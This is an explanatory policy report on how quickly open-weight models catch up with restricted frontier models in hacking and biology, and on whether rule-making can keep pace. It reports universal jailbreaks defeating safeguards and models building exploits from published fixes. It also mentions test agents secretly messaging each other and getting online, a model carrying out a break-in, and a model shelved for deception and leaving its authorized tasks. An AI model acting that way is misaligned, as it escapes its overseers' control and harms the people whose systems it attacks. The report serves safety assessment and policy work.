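Britain's AISI tested how much work it takes to defeat the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert defeated the older system's safeguards in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Defeating the newer system's safeguards took more than seven hours of expert effort, and the testers had to find a new weakness. Both attempts produced a universal jailbreak, and by December 2025 AISI had found one for every system it had tested.

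The 40-fold difference comes from one pair of systems in biology, which is among the best-defended fields. Simple, widely known jailbreaks worked on some other recent systems, and AISI often found it much easier to get harmful answers on other subjects. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Differences in ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, and AISI concluded that the developer's effort mattered most.

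Seven hours of work would not deter a government or a serious criminal group. But AISI expected a novice to need far longer, and a company that notices a jailbreak can fix the weakness and make the attacker start again. Good safeguards therefore delay misuse more than they prevent it. The delay gives everyone else time to prepare, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer".

The developer of an open-weight model cannot make such repairs. The Chinese company Z.ai said it had built several layers of protection into its GLM-5.3 model, including systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, according to the reporters Baptista and Chen. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, and simple methods defeated its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same methods failed against Claude models with their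 safeguards on. Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, but government testers had similar results with other open-weight models.

### How far behind open models are

Testers measure the lag by looking up when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. If an open-weight model from June matches a closed model from February, the lag is four months.

AISI's December 2025 report estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the frontier, based on other organizations' data about general ability. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in *The Defender's Window* in August 2026 that open-weight models with hacking abilities were "only a few months behind the frontier". His essay recommends OpenAI's security products, so he has a reason to stress the urgency, but government testers had reached similar conclusions a month earlier.

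*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports AISI's measurements from July 2026. On short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On long simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag had shrunk on AISI's tests.

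CAISI, the American government's testing institute, reached a very similar conclusion in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 at hacking and one from December 2025 in overall ability.

Other measurements are harder to reconcile. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its findings, gives an average lag of three months in October 2025. Epoch AI found an average of four months on its general index for the first months of 2026, so by this measure the lag had grown slightly. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, which would make some open-weight models look more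 capable than they are.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so capable at hacking that it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested its controls and gave selected security firms access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By the end of September, Fasano and colleagues had concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself. On this evidence, the lag was about five months.

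GLM-5.3 scored close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests building exploits. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% in Z.ai's own tests, and Mythos Preview scored 57.2% in CAISI's. Results from different testers are not strictly comparable, but Z.ai and CAISI gave the older GLM-5.2 similar scores (24.4% and 21.4%).

GLM-5.3 was further behind on broader measures of hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combined several benchmarks for Epoch AI and found that the model matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would be before Mythos Preview existed. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out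 complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

An open-weight model seems to have caught up with Mythos Preview in building exploits, though probably not in carrying out whole attacks. The second sign that the low-stakes period is ending has appeared for exploit-building at roughly the April 2026 level, because people can use this ability without effective safeguards. The fourth sign has appeared too, because Z.ai cannot recall copies of the model.

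### Did Chinese developers copy their way to the frontier?

One disputed explanation for the short lag is *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict distilling their models to build competing ones.

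Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation during talks in July, calling it a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors.

How long restrictions can work depends partly on whether copying is the main cause of the short lag. A company needs a great many answers from a model to copy it this way, and it can hardly get them from a model that only a few dozen vetted organizations may use. If copying is the main cause, restricted abilities should take longer to spread than abilities that developers sell to everyone.

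GLM-5.3 is some evidence against this. Mythos Preview was restricted from the start, yet GLM-5.3 approached its exploit-building score within about five months. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made the model by training GLM-5.2 further on a larger and more varied set of practice tasks, some of which rewarded it for finding security flaws. The model's skill at exploiting flaws also more than doubled, which Z.ai had not intended. Z.ai may also have used the outputs of publicly sold models in training, so this does not rule out copying. But a developer that can improve a model's hacking through practice does not need access to the restricted model.

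### When Astra's abilities might spread

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking. If open-weight models are four to eight months behind, one should match Astra between January and May 2027. Other estimates of the lag give somewhat different dates:

| Estimate | Ability tested | Lag | When an open model would match Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
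| AISI, December 2025 | General | 4–8 months | January–May 2027 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months | January 2027 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months | January–April 2027 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months | March–April 2027 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | General | 8–10 months | May–July 2027 |

These dates depend on the next few months resembling the past. AISI warned that it could not predict from its July result whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and Astra was another large jump. A developer might also build a model as capable as Astra and decide not to publish its weights. Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that at least one Chinese company has begun to consider the danger.

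General benchmarks are a poor guide to dangerous skills. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% in CAISI's tests, close to Mythos Preview's 92.9%. On ExploitBench, which tests building exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. This is a reason to prefer the hacking estimates in the table, though none of them measures the ability that made Astra Critical, attacking well-protected systems without human help.

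Open-weight models have been weakest at this kind of sustained work. In a joint assessment in July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models got past step 28. On ExploitBench's 41 flaws, Kimi K3 never gained the most serious kind of control over the target, while the leading models did so about 20 times on average.

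*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites these results as a sign that people may be more alarmed about open-weight models than the threat warrants. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and the institutes concluded from this that it could attack small, weakly defended businesses once it had a foothold. Reassuring results for one open-weight model also go out of date quickly. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced less than a month later, scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3.

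### Would the cost of running a model slow attackers down?

The largest open-weight models do not fit on a home computer. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each, and a good consumer graphics card holds around 32 gigabytes. An attacker would have to buy or rent specialized machines, and renting them could leave a record.

But this is unlikely to delay professional criminals much. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models they roughly matched. The criminal who used Claude for extortion in 2025 sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Cost might matter more to amateurs, but perhaps not for long. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the general performance of frontier models within a year.

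### The defender's window

Brockman argues that the lag makes repair work urgent, because defenders who get the best models a few months before attackers do can use that time to find and fix old flaws. When he tried this on his own simple website, an OpenAI product found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. In the long run, he expects AI to favor defenders, because it can write more secure code and prove mathematically that some software is safe.

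*A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed in August, asks for this on a much larger scale. It urges every organization to treat the work as an emergency and put it ahead of everything except its most critical operations. It also asks governments to pay for the work at hospitals, water utilities and local authorities that cannot afford it, and AI companies to provide money, training and access to their models.

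There is good evidence that defenders can use a head start. Fasano and colleagues report that the organizations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before comparable models became available to attackers.

However, finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Suppose open-weight models are five months behind, a software company takes three months to find and fix a flaw, and a hospital takes another three months to install the update (the last two figures are invented). The hospital will be exposed for a month, even though the company fixed the flaw two months before open-weight models caught up. A shorter lag or a slower hospital makes the exposure longer.

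Attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw it repairs. Mozilla publishes some fixes for its Firefox browser before delivering them to users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Victims would only have had to load a web page. An attacker may therefore be able to exploit a flaw with a model that could not have found it, so defenders have less time than the open-model lag suggests. The remedy is to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, which is probably easier for a company like Mozilla than for a hospital with old equipment.

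By October 2026 the volume of repairs had become a problem. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a wave of announcements of critical flaws in widely used software. Lambert took the strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working, since more people were now trying to repair the internet. He also mentions a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance but considers it weak evidence, because criminals were robbing such exchanges long before AI could help them.

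Some people think open-weight models widen the window. Z.ai argues that small security teams and volunteer maintainers of open-source software need strong models too, and says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws. Hugging Face used one of Z.ai's models to investigate OpenAI's accidental break-in. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. It also quotes Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous abilities openly, who replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

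Each argument seems right for a different kind of defender. A skilled volunteer who maintains important software gains a lot from a free model, but a hospital that cannot install updates quickly gains little and faces the same better-equipped attackers as everyone else. Attackers have already begun to experiment. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security firm Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

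The rules mostly cover closed models. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework does not yet include open-source models. Testing before release would matter even more for these models, because the developer cannot correct a mistake afterward.

### Is there a comparable window in biology?

Nobody seems to have measured the open-model lag for dangerous biology, and AISI cautions that its hacking results are not evidence about other abilities. If the general lag of four to eight months applied, then between January and May 2027 an open-weight model would match the help for amateurs that Anthropic confirmed in September 2026. The projected dates for matching Astra's hacking are the same. Open-weight models already have weaker safeguards in this field. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less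 often than other Chinese models. The test did not measure the answers' accuracy.

Defenders could do much less with those months against a biological weapon than they can in computer security. A software company can find a flaw and send the repair to millions of machines in days, but nobody can vaccinate people against a weapon that does not exist yet. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months to go from a published genetic sequence to authorization. That was exceptionally fast, but still longer than most estimates of the lag. Some defenses work against many diseases at once, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, watching for unusual outbreaks, stockpiling masks and cleaning indoor air. But governments would need years to put most of these in place, so they would need to start before a model crosses a threshold.

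Laboratory work is still difficult, as the novices in Active Site's 2025 trial found, so an open-weight model with dangerous biological knowledge might do less immediate harm than one that can hack. But defenders did not create this delay, and better models may shorten it.

The other advantage is that developers may be able to keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model altogether. AISI describes early evidence that removing some harmful material from training data can prevent a model from learning a harmful ability while leaving useful ones intact. Unlike a filter, this protection would remain after the developer published the weights, although AISI does not yet know how well it works in practice. It is probably better suited to biology than to hacking, since Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, and that training was partly why the model became much better at attacking software.

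## Estimates of how long a rehearsal period can last

For a rehearsal to work, people need enough time to try a rule, see what goes wrong and correct it. California passed SB 53, its frontier AI law, in September 2025, and a substantial outside review of it followed about 13 months later. Some forecasters expect AI to become much more dangerous in less time than that, while others think the important changes will take many years. They disagree partly because they are forecasting different events, and none of them directly estimates when failures will become too large to repair.

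### Forecasts of months

The shortest estimate concerns hacking. In August 2026, Brockman described OpenAI's accidental break-in at Hugging Face as a glimpse of what a typical attacker could do in the "upcoming months", and said every organization would have to start automating much of its security over the same period. About four months have passed since then. He was giving defenders a deadline rather than predicting a catastrophe. He expects AI to favor defenders in the long run, so hacking might become less dangerous once they catch up, but that would come too late for a rule that fails before then.

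Mowshowitz wrote in November that a "naive extrapolation" of METR's findings at Anthropic puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He said this could be wrong if METR's estimates are mistaken, research runs into a bottleneck, the results matter less than people expect, or companies stop, by choice or because someone makes them. He also quoted the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended a trend in Anthropic's internal data. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of the year.

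Todd and Mowshowitz both extrapolated from recent trends at the same company, so Todd's result does not independently confirm Mowshowitz's. Full automation of AI research would leave less time to correct each rule, but it would not in itself be a catastrophe.

### How the authors of AI 2027 revised their dates

In April 2025 the forecasting group AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group has since publicly checked its predictions several times and has moved its dates both earlier and later.

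At first, progress looked slower than the scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that progress on what they could measure was about 65% of the predicted pace. If that continued, the final stretch to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. He now thought that time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him so much that he cut his estimate of the time horizon a model would need from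 three years to one.

Kokotajlo's second reason shows how much these dates depend on judgment. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon, if any, would be enough for AI to replace the engineers. They began to prefer estimates of how much AI was speeding up engineers.

Lifland and colleagues changed their minds again in November because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. They calculated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of their original scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. The term roughly means that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers with no AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029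 at 50%.

His expected date therefore moved by about a year in three months. The group published quickly because it thought the news was urgent, and warned that its modeling might contain errors. It deserves credit for revising its forecasts openly, but a legislature cannot tell from a date this unstable whether it has time to correct a law once or twice.

### Forecasts of years

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence would follow. On this view, a new ability may do little, good or bad, until people have reorganized their work around it.

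This argument is persuasive for harms that need wide adoption. Before AI loan approvals can badly hurt a bank, the bank has to decide to use them, train its staff and connect its systems, and regulators can watch all of that happen. The argument is much weaker for hacking, where slow organizational change increases the danger because attackers can adopt a new model faster than a hospital can install updates.

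Legislatures are slow organizations too. Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. Kapoor and colleagues would probably expect this slowness, since they urge institutional reform and consider societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks.

A Forecasting Research Institute survey about Active Site's laboratory trial also suggests a longer window, at least for biological weapons made by amateurs. After respondents learned that 5.2% of novices with AI had completed the core tasks in 2025, they forecast the results of repeat trials. Their median forecasts were 7% for 2026 and 11% for 2030. If these are right, the difficulty of laboratory work will keep most amateurs from succeeding for years. But people tend to anchor on a number they have just learned, and forecasters have been badly wrong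 about AI and biology before.

### The biology warning that came years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%.

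The institute then asked how the estimate would change if AI reached various levels of ability. If AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times the original estimate.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert surveyed did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a virology troubleshooting test until after 2030. When the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3, they found that it had already reached that level by April 2025, months after the survey. Anyone who had scheduled stronger rules for the experts' date would have been about five years late. Rules that take effect when a model passes a given test avoid this problem, as long as someone runs the test.

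Later forecasters did not seem to think the risk had increased fivefold in April 2025. The institute began its survey about the Active Site trial after August 2025, months after o3 had reached the level. The 77 respondents' median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak was still 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after they learned how little AI had helped the novices. They were different people from the first group, and the institute had widened the definition to include outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Even so, either the first group had exaggerated how much the test mattered or the second group did not take o3's result into account.

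Experts in the two surveys also erred in opposite directions, expecting AI to pass the virology test much later than it did and to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast that 40% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, compared with 16% for the generalist forecasters. AI can therefore pass a test of an ability years earlier than experts expected without the corresponding harm being equally close.

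Even if the risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people were 1.5% a year, a five-year rehearsal would most likely end without one, because the chance of at least one in that time would be about 7% (1 − 0.985^5). But few people would describe a 7% chance of that many deaths as low stakes.

The experts thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. They put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell back to 0.4% if developers kept their models closed and resistant to jailbreaks, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Governments can still require those checks, but open-weight models already make the first condition hard to meet.

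### How long one round of rule-making takes

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a detailed review published in November for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later rules, which suggests that California had something like a rehearsal in mind. Companies design their own precautions and disclose their reasons, and government bodies gain powers to check the companies' claims.

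In their review, Ziosi and colleagues found plenty to correct. They want California to improve its ability to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They are not hostile critics, as their lead writer, Scott Singer, also co-wrote the California report that first set out the law's approach.

Other states are following. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, The Paypers reported in November. It gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

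If one round of rule-making takes 13 months, as it did in California, we can divide the time left by 13 to see how many rounds would fit:

| Time left from December 2026 | Rounds | State laws at the end of that time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5 | New York's law is five months old, and Illinois has had no audits |
| 18 months | 1.4 | Illinois is in its first year of audits |
| 60 months | 4.6 | Illinois is in its fourth year of audits |

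Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, about 13 months from now. If they are right, there is time for one more round of rehearsal.

This calculation is generous in some ways. It starts when California passed the law, so it leaves out the time spent writing it. Counting from September 2024, when Governor Newsom requested the advice behind SB 53, makes the round about 25 months long and roughly halves every figure in the middle column. The calculation also treats the round as complete once a review has identified mistakes, although legislators still have to correct them. The models also change during the round. If time horizons double every four months, they grow nearly tenfold in 13 months, so legislators may be correcting a rule on the basis of models that nobody uses any more.

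In other ways the calculation is too pessimistic. Officials can often change guidance without a new law, so later rounds may be faster than the first. Federal officials designed their voluntary hacking tests in about two months, though designing a scheme is only the start of a round.

States can also run trials in parallel. California, New York and Illinois could learn in one round what would take a single state several, such as whether a 72-hour deadline produces better incident reports than a 15-day one. But the three laws cover many of the same companies, and a company may follow the strictest rule everywhere, which would make the states hard to compare. Parallel trials also can't reveal a problem any sooner if it takes a year to appear.

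Congress could end these trials by barring states from making their own rules. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei argues that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees and would let Congress override the states only on the specific matters that a federal law already covers.

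In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) points out that the people who manage nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks built trust and common procedures over decades. He argues that with AI, the possible harm is growing while the time to respond is shrinking, so learning from real failures becomes undesirable or infeasible.

Mengesha proposes that a public authority describe possible emergencies and ask AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies to file plans for responding to them. The authority could then compare the plans, look for gaps and hold drills. A drill might take days instead of 13 months, so even a six-month window would leave time for many of them. But drills mainly prepare people for failures that somebody has imagined. OpenAI did not foresee that its test agents would find a way to leave each other messages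 and get online, so no drill would have covered that.

### Can developers gain time by slowing down?

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei described the company's own measures. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, according to CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the company had delayed the full use of one model by its own staff and postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January.

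Anthropic said no incident prompted the training delay. It used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but fixing them was a sensible use of the time.

Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only about a month longer than planned for a new version. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was separate from the company's two-week training pause in the summer.

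Pausing a release keeps new abilities away from the public, but the company can still use the unreleased model to build the next one. A pause would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, since an unreleased model carried out most of that attack. It may also leave legislators and independent researchers with less to observe. Delaying training does more to slow the arrival of dangerous abilities, but Anthropic's six-week delay is only about a tenth as long as California's 13-month round.

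Anthropic is also trying a more lasting way to slow AI development. Each time it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on making future models more capable. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, as The Straits Times notes, though he says Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

If a company trained four such models a year (an invented figure), 14-day waits would keep its newest model out of this research for 56 days of the year. Waits of the length Amodei recommends would keep it out for 240 to 360 days. Researchers could use the previous model in the meantime, so the waits would delay progress by less than these totals. Waits of 14 days would probably have only a small effect.

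A more basic objection is that other developers will carry on. Anthropic used this argument when it weakened its policy in February, and again when it proposed a coordinated slowdown, according to an analysis published by Fudan University.

The objection is right about long pauses but not about short ones. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If it delays its next model by six weeks, the world reaches that level of ability six weeks later, but a six-month delay gains only three months because the rival will get there first. Lotz reported that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By his account, then, one company acting alone can gain at most a few months, much less time than a full round of rule-making takes.

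A company that slows down alone also shortens defenders' head start. If open-weight developers keep their pace, delaying a restricted model by six weeks gives defenders six fewer weeks with it before attackers get something comparable. With a lag of five months, defenders lose more than a quarter of their head start. The company could reduce this loss by giving vetted defenders early access while it holds back the general release.

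Companies would gain more by slowing down together, and some of them now say they want to. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) doubts such plans, arguing that companies are unlikely to join a new institution if they have to share data and might lose a competitive advantage.

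Experiments support that doubt. Mengesha cites games modeled on climate change, in which players must together contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. When players do not know the threshold for disaster, cooperation collapses, even among people who would prefer to cooperate. AI companies are in a similar position, because nobody knows when the low-stakes window will close.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law that includes speed limits on AI that improves itself. Such a law could bind every company that operates in the United States. He calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He recommends holding safety talks with China while keeping export controls in place. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, but objects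 that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence, which pushes its competitors both to race and to copy its safety practices.

A speed limit would also have to become law before it was needed. In California, a year passed between Newsom's request for advice and the passage of SB 53. If Congress took as long, it would pass the limit around the end of 2027. By then, the superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect might already exist. Legislators can already study Anthropic's 14-day wait. If the company publishes how much the wait slowed its research, Congress will have some evidence for choosing between 14 days and 90.
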